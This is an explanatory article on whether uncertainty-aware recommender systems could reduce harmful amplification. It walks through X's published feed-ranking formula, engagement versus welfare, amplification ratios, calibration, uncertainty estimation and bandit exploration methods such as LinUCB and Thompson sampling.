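# Uncertainty-aware recommendation: can calibrated doubt reduce harmful amplification?

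## What does a feed rank by, and when does it amplify harm?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person from a collection too large to browse, such as an online shop's products or a streaming service's films. On social media, it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos a user sees on opening the app. The simplest feed lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and some services still offer it as an option. Most large platforms now default to a ranked feed, which orders posts using machine-learning estimates of what each user will do with each one.

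The estimates concern engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Most people care more about user welfare, which is how much better or worse off a person is for having seen an item. Platforms cannot observe welfare directly, so they use engagement as a proxy. Much of the criticism of feeds is about this substitution. People reply to posts that make them angry and watch videos they later regret watching, and a feed ranked by replies and watch time then shows them more of both.

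One proposed remedy is a recommender that tracks its uncertainty about welfare and amplifies content less when that uncertainty is large. Whether this could work depends on how the feed ranks items.

### One request through X's feed

In 2023 X, then called Twitter, became the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). X has released several versions since, so its "For You" feed is convenient to follow from end to end.

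When a user opens the app, the system loads that user's recent activity and list of followed accounts, then gathers candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources, Thunder and Phoenix, in the notes to its code. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

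Scoring comes next. A larger Phoenix model estimates, for every remaining post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author and so on. It also estimates the probability that the user will mark the post "not interested", or mute, block or report. X's notes give the rule that combines these estimates:

Final score = Σ (weight<sub>i</sub> × P(action<sub>i</sub>))

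A feed orders items by a ranking score. On X, staff choose the constant weights used in that score. Social Media Today listed the main ones from the August code: 20 for copying a link, about 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

Two posts with made-up probabilities show the arithmetic. One is a landscape by a photographer the user follows, and the other is an angry political post from a stranger.

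| Predicted action | Weight | Landscape: probability | Contribution | Political post: probability | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Not interested | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.172 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Sum | | | 0.107 | | 0.201 |

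The user is five times as likely to like the landscape as the political post, but the political post scores nearly twice as high, mostly because of the replies.

The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of past actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that reports are far rarer than likes, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and only a large weight lets them affect the order at all. People who divided 234 by 0.5 after the August release were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

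The system then adjusts the summed scores, mostly through demotions, which lower an item's rank without removing it. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, which lowers the political post to 0.151, still ahead of the landscape. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and so on to a floor of 25%. Posts with a negative total go to the bottom. The system then selects 50 posts, runs visibility checks for things like spam, violence and gore, and shows 35, with advertisements in between. Of these checks, 26 apply only to posts from accounts the user does not follow.

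X often changes these weights. Twitter's 2023 documentation gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, according to an early analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite; by August 2026 the factor was ten. Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that a January 2026 release appeared to leave the weights out. The August release restored them, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The most recent figures come from a weaker source, Mick, an X user who reads each release with a chatbot's help. In early December, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* put the weight of a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, with a report still at −234. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, a limit that Bekavac and Mayer stress for code releases in general.

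The form of the ranking rule has changed less than its weights. In each version, a model predicts users' behaviour and a person decides how much each behaviour counts.

### Engagement and the things it stands in for

"What users want" can mean several things. Engagement is what people do. Stated satisfaction is what they say when asked in a survey whether a post was worth their time. A considered preference is what they would choose on reflection, and well-being is how their lives actually go. These can conflict. For example, someone might watch an hour of celebrity gossip, rate most of the clips as entertaining, wish the app had offered less of it, and be tired and short-tempered the next day.

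Engagement data are plentiful, but data on satisfaction, considered preferences and well-being are not. Every post that appears on a screen automatically produces an engagement record, since scrolling past is also behaviour. Satisfaction data exist only when a platform asks and a user answers; X's code reserves the twelfth slot of the feed for a survey, but shows one only some of the time. Considered preferences require reflection, which scrolling does not encourage. Well-being changes over weeks and for many reasons at once, so nobody can trace a change to a single post. In experiments that asked people to stay off social media, participants seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Such experiments measure the effect of a whole platform, so they provide no data about individual posts for training a ranking model.

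Engagement data is abundant, but it can mislead even a platform that wants its users to be happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model gives each user a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item and gives up W by not doing something else. After each item, it has had enough with probability 1 − q. If the reflective side were fully in charge, a session would last 1/(1 − q) items on average, and longer sessions would mean happier users. But each item also has a probability p of triggering the impulsive side, which goes straight on to the next item. Once the reflective side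 has had enough, the user therefore sees another p/(1 − p) items on average and gives up W on each.

Take W = 1, v = 1.3 and q = 0.9. With p at zero, the session lasts 10 items and leaves the user 3 units better off. If the platform shifts to catchier material and p rises to one half, the session grows to 11 items and the benefit falls to 2. At p = 2/3, the session lasts 12 items and the benefit is 1. At p = 0.8, it would last 14 items and leave the user 1 unit worse off, so a user who foresees this loss stops opening the app. Staff who track session length would see it rise steadily until the user quits. Sessions can also lengthen because the user benefits more. If p stays at zero and better material raises q to 0.92, the session lasts 12.5 items and the benefit grows to 3.75. Staff cannot distinguish the two cases from session length alone. The model is theoretical, so it shows that engagement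 can mislead in this way, but not how often it does.

An item's engagement bias is the part of its engagement that does not reflect welfare. Platforms know about some of this bias. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the fact that Twitter's formula appeared to leave out passive signals, such as pausing over a post, because optimising for them promotes material that people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 code gives viewing time a small weight, 0.004 per predicted second. X has also been adding corrections, and its newest code has labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with the reply label earns nothing for predicted replies, but Mick could not establish from the public code whether the final switch for this is on.

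### Amplification is a ratio

Whether a feed amplifies harmful content depends on what it is compared with. Amplification here means a kind of content's share of exposure under a ranking, divided by its share under a stated baseline. If hostile political posts make up 12% of what people see in a ranked feed and would make up 8% in a chronological feed of followed accounts, their amplification is 12/8 = 1.5.

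The numerator can stay fixed while the answer moves a long way. With invented shares for some other baselines:

| Baseline | Hostile posts' share | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 8% | 1.5 |
| The day's most-liked posts | 15% | 0.8 |
| The platform's previous ranking | 12% | 1.0 |
| Every post published that day | 3% | 4.0 |

A platform's press office could correctly cite the second row, and a critic could correctly cite the fourth. Researchers often compare against the chronological feed because users could have had it. For example, the study of 715 X users in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) compares the "For You" feed with the "Following" feed. But a chronological feed is not neutral. It favours accounts that post constantly, and it depends on whom people follow, which the ranked feed has influenced by suggesting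 accounts.

It also differs from a ranked feed in two ways, since X's "For You" feed adds posts from strangers as well as reordering the existing ones. A third measurement, the share of hostile posts in the candidate pool, separates the two effects. If that share is 11%, retrieval accounts for a factor of 11/8 = 1.375 and everything after it for a factor of 12/11 ≈ 1.09, which multiply to the overall 1.5. In that case, a more careful ranking score would leave most of the increase in place, because the hostile posts had already entered at retrieval.

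The amplification ratio compares shares, so it doesn't account for how many posts people read. If the ranked feed also leads people to read 200 posts a day instead of the 100 they would have read in chronological order, they see 24 hostile posts instead of 8. Their exposure has tripled, but the ratio is still 1.5.

Some of the literature uses "amplification" in another sense. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), it means that a user's own taste grows stronger as recommendations reinforce it. That process can raise the ratio over time, but the ratio measures what is on the screen rather than the change in the person.

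### Harm to the viewer and harm to others

The total effect of showing a post is w + e, where w is the effect on the viewer's welfare and e is the effect on everyone else. A video that urges a teenager to starve harms the viewer, so w is negative. A false rumour that a named shopkeeper abuses children may entertain its readers but harms the shopkeeper, who may not even have an account, so w may be positive while e is strongly negative.

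X scores a post only by the viewer's predicted reactions. The negative terms are the probabilities that this viewer will mute, block or report, and X says they are meant to push down posts the user would probably dislike. They protect the shopkeeper only weakly, because the readers who enjoy the rumour most are the least likely to report it, so it stays high in their feeds. People sometimes report a post on someone else's behalf, which gives the score some information about others. Any other protection for third parties has to come from the visibility checks, which are separate from the score.

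The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it names recommender design as a factor in those risks. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, the risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections and public health. Much of this harm falls on people other than the viewer.

Replacing engagement with a model of user welfare would not close this gap. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, so that 70% of the posts it gave a 70% chance of leaving the viewer better off did so, it would be an excellent guide to w but would not estimate e. A platform could build a second model for e, but that would change what is being predicted, which better calibration of the first model cannot do.

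### Two explanations for harmful amplification

The standard way for a system to revise its doubt is Bayesian updating. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses belief before seeing some data, and a posterior expresses belief afterwards. Suppose a platform wants to estimate what fraction of viewers are better off for seeing a certain kind of post. Its prior is centred on 50% and carries as much weight as four earlier answers, two good and two bad. If 8 of 10 surveyed viewers then report that they are better off, the posterior is centred on 10/14, or 71%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If 80 of 100 do, it is centred on 79%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. More data of the same kind make the posterior narrower, whether or not they measure welfare. If the platform treats likes as a measure of welfare, the posterior narrows just as fast around the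 rate of liking.

With that in place, there are two ways to explain why a feed would amplify content that leaves people worse off.

The first explanation is overconfidence. X's formula doesn't account for how uncertain each predicted probability is, so two posts with the same predictions get the same sum even if one prediction rests on a million observations and the other on ten. Small errors can change the ranking. In the example above, the political post led the landscape by 0.151 to 0.107 after the discount for strangers. Had the model put the chance of a report at 5 in 10,000 instead of 2, the political post would have scored 0.098 and ranked below the landscape. A difference that small is hard to estimate for a new post or a new user. If this explanation is right, harmful posts get through where the model has little evidence, and a feed that lowered the scores of uncertain items, or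 gathered better data on them, would show fewer.

The second is objective misspecification, which means optimising a target that differs systematically from the one intended. If every probability in the example is exactly right but the weight of a reply is lowered from 5 to 3, the landscape scores 0.087 and the angry political post 0.061. The political post had ranked first because the feed gave replies so much weight, and perfect knowledge of who would reply would have kept it there. Harm of this sort should appear as much in popular, thoroughly measured content as in obscure content, and more engagement data would make the feed better at finding harmful posts to promote.

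So the explanations lead to different predictions about where the harm occurs, how more data affects it, and which fix works. They overlap where a platform is unsure how valuable a reply is, as well as whether a post will get one, and this is where the case for uncertainty-aware recommendation is strongest. A feed that included this uncertainty in its score could, in principle, discount replies before anyone had shown them to be a bad sign. To do that, the system must treat the weights as uncertain and learn about them, and it needs evidence on welfare other than engagement.

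## What can a recommender be uncertain about, and when does doubt change the ranking?

Suppose a platform finds that 40% of the people who see an angry political post engage with it. Staff guess that each engagement leaves the viewer 0.8 units better off, on a scale where 1 is the benefit of a video the viewer is clearly glad to have seen. The post's expected welfare is then 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. The platform can be unsure about four things here that need different remedies.

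| Object of doubt | For the angry post | What would reduce the doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome of one showing | Will this viewer engage tonight? | Nothing, if the model is already perfect |
| The engagement rate | Is it really 40%, or nearer 35%? | More showings |
| The welfare that engagement implies | Does engaging leave people better off? | Surveys or experiments |
| Which notion of welfare counts | Tonight's enjoyment, or next month's mood? | A decision about values |

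A viewer either engages or scrolls on, and even a perfect model could only give the 40% chance of engagement. This leftover variation is aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about the rate itself is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data (*Harnessing Light for Cold-Start Recommendations*, 2025). The standard error of the observed rate is about 5 percentage points after 100 showings and half a point after 10,000, but the next viewer is just as hard to predict. *GUIDER* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two users who are both hard to predict, one because their tastes are erratic and the other because they have hardly used the service. A longer history mainly helps with the second.

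Doubt about the welfare that engagement implies is also epistemic, but more engagement data can't reduce it. Doubt about which notion of welfare counts can remain after perfect measurement. Suppose viewers value each engagement at 1.6 when asked on the spot and at 0 when asked a week later. A platform that gives the two answers equal weight gets an average of 0.8 again. Repeating the surveys won't resolve the difference because both results are accurate, so somebody has to decide how much each answer counts.

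Published work mostly concerns uncertainty about the outcome of a single showing and about the engagement rate. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes earlier research as centred on individual predictions such as click rates, where the uncertainty is usually attributed to accidental clicks and changes in the data. Studies of language-model recommenders generally count a ranking as right if it puts the item the user chose near the top. Some research predicts film ratings, which are closer to stated satisfaction, but doesn't examine whether a film that viewers rated highly did them any good.

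### Calibration, in two senses

The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |predicted<sub>b</sub> − observed<sub>b</sub>|

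Suppose a model gives 800 posts a 10% chance of a like and 200 posts a 40% chance, and users like 8% of the first group and 50% of the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates, weighted by group size, which is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percentage points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 10 points.

Low calibration error doesn't make a model useful for ranking. If users like 5% of all posts, a model that gives every post a 5% chance of being liked has no calibration error, but it can't rank one post above another.

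Improving calibration often leaves a feed unchanged. In *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, Kweon (2024) points out that ranking scores are usually arbitrary numbers, so one user might have a 30% chance of liking the third item on their list while another has a 90% chance of liking the third item on theirs. Kweon fits a curve that turns each score into a probability, and because higher scores get higher probabilities, the order stays the same.

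That argument holds only when a feed ranks posts by a single prediction, and X's formula adds up several. In the earlier example, the political post scored 0.201 and the landscape 0.107 before the discount for strangers. If the model had been predicting twice as many replies as occur, correcting this would lower the political post to 0.051 and the landscape to 0.082, putting the landscape first. Better calibration changes the ranking here by correcting the predictions, but the feed still doesn't account for how uncertain they are.

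In "calibrated recommendations", a term Harald Steck introduced in 2018, the mix of genres in the recommended list matches the mix in the user's history. *Towards Confidence-aware Calibrated Recommendation* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and colleagues, 2022) follows Steck in comparing each genre's share of the history, p, with its share of the list, q. One measure of the mismatch is the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²), which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the genres don't overlap. For someone whose history is 70% comedy and 30% romance, a list with 50% comedy, 30% romance and 20% action scores 0.33. This is different from calibrated uncertainty, because none of these numbers is the probability that the user will enjoy an item. If angry politics makes up 30% of someone's history, it also makes up 30% of a list that is perfectly calibrated in Steck's sense.

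Naghiaei and colleagues do account for some uncertainty. A user who has watched nine comedies and one action film has the same genre proportions as a user who has watched 90 and 10, but the estimate from the shorter history has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the longer one. Their method therefore matches genres less strictly for users with short histories. On a small set of film ratings, this raised precision by about 2.5% compared with strict matching for everyone.

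### How to estimate uncertainty

Recommenders normally produce one score per item, so engineers need a second number to measure its uncertainty. The simplest method is to count how many people have rated the item. More elaborate methods measure how much the score moves when something arbitrary about the model changes, or train the model to output a variance.

An ensemble is several copies of a model that start training from different random settings. If five copies predict ratings of 3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.4, the prediction is their mean, 4.0, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation, 0.26. Training five models takes a lot of compute, but dropout gets a similar spread from a single model by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. In *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) run the model 50 times, drop each part of the user's representation with 20%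 probability, and take the variance of the scores as the uncertainty. A Bayesian last layer replaces the fixed weights at the end of the network with probability distributions, so one pass gives both a mean and a variance.

With a learned variance, the network has an extra output, σ², and the training loss for each example is

(error²) / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

A large σ² makes the first term small and the second large. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ² = error², so the network minimizes the loss by reporting a variance equal to its typical squared error on similar examples. This variance includes the randomness of individual outcomes, so a post that half of viewers like gets a large variance even if the platform has measured that rate to a tenth of a percentage point.

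All of these methods depend on what the training data contain. Five models trained on replies to the angry post will all predict that about 40% of viewers engage, but the match between their predictions gives no information about the 0.8.

### How well the estimates track errors

Coscrato and Bridge (2023), in *Estimating and Evaluating the Uncertainty of Rating Predictions and Top-n Recommendations*, compared nine uncertainty estimates on 25 million film ratings from MovieLens and 100 million from Netflix. If an estimate works, more uncertain predictions should have larger errors. The ensemble made the most accurate predictions in the study, but the correlation between its uncertainty and its errors was only 0.03 on MovieLens and 0.04 on Netflix. A much cruder method had the highest correlation on MovieLens (0.35) and nearly the highest on Netflix (0.28). It estimates uncertainty by adding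 one number for the user to one for the film, both fitted to the errors of an earlier model.

The ensemble also assigned higher uncertainty to films with more ratings (a correlation of 0.59 on MovieLens). A platform that used it to penalise uncertain items would have ranked the best-known films lower.

The uncertainty estimates performed worse when Coscrato and Bridge turned from single ratings to recommendation lists. The crude method that had done so well on ratings did badly on lists. Removing the most uncertain films from the candidates improved the top ten for only three of the nine estimates, and for one of those only on Netflix. Coscrato and Bridge suggest this is because the top of a list consists of unusually high predictions, which are noisier than average ones.

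Li and colleagues calculate uncertainty for a whole list instead. They treat each item's score as a bell curve, work out the probability that each item really belongs above the ones below it, and combine these into a probability for the whole order. Lists with a low probability count as uncertain. Across six datasets and five recommenders, the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy averaged −0.17 with ensembles, −0.20 with dropout and −0.22 with a Bayesian last layer. More uncertain lists therefore tended to be less accurate, as they should be, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in accuracy. Adding up the variances of the individual items did worse still, with a correlation of practically zero in a synthetic test.

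The same problem arises in recommenders that give a language model a user's history and ask it to rank a set of candidates. *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) measures uncertainty as the spread of probability over possible rankings, and separates out the part due to the prompt. According to the review in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a wider spread in that work was strongly associated with worse rankings.

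A larger comparison found a much weaker link between uncertainty and failed rankings. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (November 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested eight uncertainty signals on 4,000 cases with 20 candidates each. A ranking failed if it left the item the user had chosen out of the top ten. They scored each signal by the chance that it rates a random failed ranking as more uncertain than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best signal with Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.628, but the same signal scored 0.447 with Qwen3-8B, where a different signal was best at 0.559. The prompt-splitting approach scored 0.546 with Llama and 0.559 with Qwen.

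A platform could use the best Llama signal to discard the most uncertain fifth of its rankings and reduce the failure rate from 39% to about 36%. The signal's score fell to 0.547 when the chosen item was obscure, which is discouraging for catching harmful posts where evidence is thin. But both models are small, and 46% of Llama's rankings in the main condition repeated or reversed the order of the candidates, so I wouldn't assume that much better rankers have equally poor uncertainty signals.

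Acting on weak signals can still raise accuracy. Xu and colleagues treat a language model's raw scores as evidence, and separate doubt due to ambiguous tastes from doubt due to too little evidence. When both are high, their system mixes in the most popular items. When only evidence is short, it shuffles some of the next-best candidates, and when only tastes are ambiguous, it diversifies the list. On grocery data, this raised a standard ranking score from 0.36 to 0.59. The system had to find a user's real next purchase among 99 products picked at random, most of them probably obscure, so favouring popular products may account for part of the gain. On a social feed, falling back on popular items would mean showing whatever is already getting the most engagement to the users the system is unsure about.

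Unlike the others, Shao and colleagues' own method deals with satisfaction. It gives each video a mean score and a learned variance, and trains the variance to be larger when the predicted behaviours conflict, for example when a video ranks high for comments and low for likes. Across 3 million samples, the variance correlated at 0.65 with the gap between behaviour-based and questionnaire-based rankings. This is far stronger than the other results, and it suggests that conflicting behaviour is a usable sign that engagement no longer reflects satisfaction.

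The variance gives the size of the gap but not its direction, so it can't show whether a video should rank higher or lower. It would also stay small for a video that people watch to the end, comment on and share out of disgust. Kuaishou uses the variance to give conflicting examples more weight in training. This brought rankings closer to the questionnaire answers in offline tests, but the seven-day live test measured only behaviour, including long views, which rose by 1.1% to 1.6%.

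### When doubt changes the order

We can now compare the angry post with a cooking video and a newcomer's video. The standard deviations describe doubt about each item's average welfare and exclude the randomness of single showings. For the angry post, nearly all of the doubt is about the welfare that engagement implies. Staff estimate this welfare at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so this source alone gives the post a standard deviation of 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. For the newcomer's video, the doubt comes from having few showings.

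| Item | Expected welfare | Standard deviation | Penalty of 0.25 deviations | Bonus of 1 deviation | Angry post's welfare per engagement corrected to −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking video | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Angry post | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Newcomer's video | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A feed that ranks by expected welfare puts the angry post first, and the second column of numbers doesn't affect the order. Suppose people look at the top slot 90% of the time and the next slot 50% of the time. Expected welfare is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.438 with the angry post on top, and 0.430 with the cooking video on top. The calculation uses only the means, even if the errors in the estimates are correlated. This result assumes that the welfare from different items adds together and that the platform learns nothing useful for later.

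Expected welfare already includes a post's chance of doing serious harm, so a 1% risk of losing 50 units lowers the mean by 0.5. Uncertainty affects the order only if it changes the means by different amounts, if the platform adds a penalty or bonus for it, or if the platform can do something other than rank.

Choosing the highest of many estimates tends to select one that is too high, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If three items are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.085 on average. With 1,000 such items, it will be too high by 0.32 on average.

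The Bayesian remedy is to pull estimates towards a prior average. Pulling them all by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. Halving the three expected values, for example, gives 0.16, 0.15 and 0.125, in the same order. The order can change when less certain estimates move further. Suppose a new post has 3 likes from 10 showings and an old one has 2,500 from 10,000, giving raw rates of 30% and 25%. With a prior centred on 10% and weighted as 50 showings, the new post's estimate falls to 13% and the old one's stays at 25%.

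The expected values in the table already include any such shrinkage. Shrinkage barely changes the angry post's engagement rate, which is estimated from thousands of showings. It could lower the 0.8, but only if the platform had evidence that engagement is usually worth less.

Subtracting a risk penalty of a quarter of a standard deviation puts the cooking video first, the angry post second and the newcomer last. Any penalty above 0.07 standard deviations moves the cooking video to the top, but the angry post stays ahead of the newcomer until the penalty exceeds 0.41. On a feed that shows 35 posts at a time, moving the angry post from first to second is only a small demotion.

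Coscrato and Bridge also test ranking items by their probability of exceeding a threshold. If the threshold is zero welfare and the uncertainty is bell-shaped, that probability is almost 100% for the cooking video, 95% for the newcomer and 84% for the angry post, which now ranks last.

Both approaches depend on measuring the right uncertainty. If the platform took the 0.8 as given and counted only its uncertainty about the engagement rate, the angry post's standard deviation would be about 0.004. The penalty would leave the post in first place at 0.319 and lower the newcomer's score by nearly 0.04. Risk-averse scoring that counts only this uncertainty protects popular harmful posts from new competitors.

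Bandit algorithms, which learn from the results of their own choices, often add an **exploration bonus** for uncertainty. A bonus of one deviation lifts the newcomer from third place to second, which makes sense because showing the video reveals how people respond to it. The bonus also lifts the angry post to 0.64. If the feed records only engagement, that increase is unjustified, because showing the post would only give the platform more data on the 40%, which it already knows.

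**Asking or abstaining.** A platform can also survey people before it ranks items. Suppose it has one slot to fill and could first learn one item's true average welfare. With bell-shaped uncertainty, learning the angry post's value would raise expected welfare by about 0.12 per showing, because the platform could switch to the cooking video if that value turned out to be low. The gain would be 0.03 for the newcomer and 0.005 for the cooking video. So the uncertainty estimates are a good guide to where to send surveys, even if they never enter the ranking score.

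Abstaining means leaving an item out or showing a shorter list. Kweon uses calibrated probabilities to choose a list length for each user, stopping where further items would lower the expected benefit. When a system can abstain, the scale of the estimates matters as well as their order. If a feed shows only items above 0.20, all three qualify, but none would if their estimates were halved. Conformal methods also abstain this way, using held-out data to set the cut-offs.

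**Correcting the mean.** Suppose the surveys show that each engagement with the angry post is worth −0.5. Its expected welfare becomes 0.40 × −0.5 = −0.20, so even a feed that doesn't model uncertainty ranks it below both videos. The staff had originally put the chance of a value that low or lower at about 5%, but ranking by expected welfare still placed the post first. To lower its score to zero without the surveys, the platform would have needed a penalty of one standard deviation, which would also have cut the newcomer's score from 0.25 to 0.10.

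## Does exploration change what a feed amplifies?

A feed collects data about a post mainly by showing it. If the system always shows the posts it already scores highest, it gets no new data on the others, and a bad score based on five views may never change. Exploration means showing a post partly to learn about it. This affects amplification immediately by changing which posts people see, and later because people's responses change what the feed promotes.

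In the earlier example, hostile posts made up 12% of a ranked feed, 8% of a chronological feed and 3% of everything published that day. If the platform filled 5% of the ranked feed's slots with random posts from that day, the hostile share would immediately fall to 0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 3% = 11.55%, and amplification would fall from 1.5 to 1.44. The later effect can be much larger, and it can raise or lower amplification depending on which responses the system counts as success.

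### Bandits and regret

Most exploration algorithms come from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payout rates. Each pull gives information about only one machine, so the gambler has to divide the pulls between the machine that looks best and machines that might be better.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the choice of a story for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem. Each article is an arm, each visit is a pull, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. An algorithm's regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm:

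Regret(T) = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> reward of the best arm] − E[Σ<sub>t</sub> reward of the chosen arm]

The sums run over T visits. If the best choices would have produced 500 clicks in 10,000 visits and the algorithm's choices produced 460, its regret is 40 clicks. An algorithm that keeps choosing at random loses the same number of clicks per visit on average, however long it runs, so its regret grows in proportion to T. In the simplest version of the problem, the regret of the best algorithms grows only with the logarithm of T, so their average loss per visit shrinks towards zero.

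A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest estimate, can get stuck on a worse one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises to 75%. It then keeps choosing that option, and the estimate settles at 70%, still above the 50% estimate for the two untested options.

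The simplest remedy is to choose at random on a fixed share of visits. This wastes trials on options already known to be bad, so better methods explore the options whose value is still uncertain.

### LinUCB and Thompson sampling

LinUCB, the algorithm from the Yahoo work, gives each article the score

xᵀθ̂<sub>a</sub> + α √(xᵀA<sub>a</sub><sup>−1</sup>x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the visitor and the article, and θ̂<sub>a</sub> is a list of learned weights for article a. The first term is the estimated chance of a click. The square root measures the standard error of that estimate, and α sets how many standard errors the algorithm adds. On each visit, the algorithm:

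1. calculates the score of every available article,
2. shows the article with the highest score,
3. adds xxᵀ to A<sub>a</sub> for that article, and adds x to a second tally, b<sub>a</sub>, if the visitor clicks,
4. recalculates the weights as θ̂<sub>a</sub> = A<sub>a</sub><sup>−1</sup>b<sub>a</sub>.

The matrix A<sub>a</sub> starts as the identity matrix, so with a single feature that always equals 1, it is the number of showings plus one. Suppose an older article has 30 clicks from 99 showings. Its estimate is 30/100 = 0.30 and its standard error is 1/√100 = 0.10. A new article with 1 click from 3 showings has an estimate of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.50. With α = 1, the scores are 0.40 and 0.75, so the new article gets the next showing. If the new article's click rate turns out to be 20%, its score drops below 0.40 after about 22 more showings, and the feed shows the older article again.

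With more features, the bonus also depends on the visitor. An article shown to thousands of sports fans may still get a large bonus for a visitor who never reads about sport. In a replay of logs of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored these features.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses random draws instead of a bonus. The system keeps a posterior for each option's success rate, draws one random value from each posterior, and shows the option with the highest draw. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the posterior is a beta distribution, which needs only two counts. Both usually start at 1. A success adds 1 to the first count, and a failure adds 1 to the second.

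Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in 5. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, which is about 82%, 0% and 18% respectively. The second and third have both succeeded 40% of the time, but the system has enough data to rule out the second.

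### How large feeds explore

Google researchers used Thompson sampling to pick thumbnails on a short-video platform with billions of videos. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a few candidate frames from each video and learns which one leads to a visit or sustained viewing rather than a skip. The researchers preferred Thompson sampling to an upper-confidence method like LinUCB because feedback arrives late, and a fixed score would give everyone the same frame until new data came in. Thompson sampling keeps varying the frame in the meantime because it draws at random.

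Choosing thumbnails by Thompson sampling raised "satisfied" clicks per view by 1.7% and "satisfied" engagement by 3.2%, compared with using a fixed frame from the middle of the video. Choosing them at random lowered the same measures by 0.9% and 1.0%. Satisfaction here means long watch time and actions such as likes and saves, so the result shows that targeted exploration finds more engaging thumbnails, but not that viewers were better off.

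Thompson sampling's results also depend on its starting assumptions. If both counts start at 1, an untried option has an estimated success rate of 50%, which is far too high where most options succeed a few percent of the time. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, point out that systems often update only every few hours, so a weak new option can keep its inflated estimate for thousands of showings. On the gaming platform Roblox, they instead chose a prior that gave each new thumbnail a 10% chance of beating the current best. They also stopped discarding the data on existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived. Over 20 days, the share of showings that went to thumbnails that eventually lost fell from 64.1% to 50.6%.

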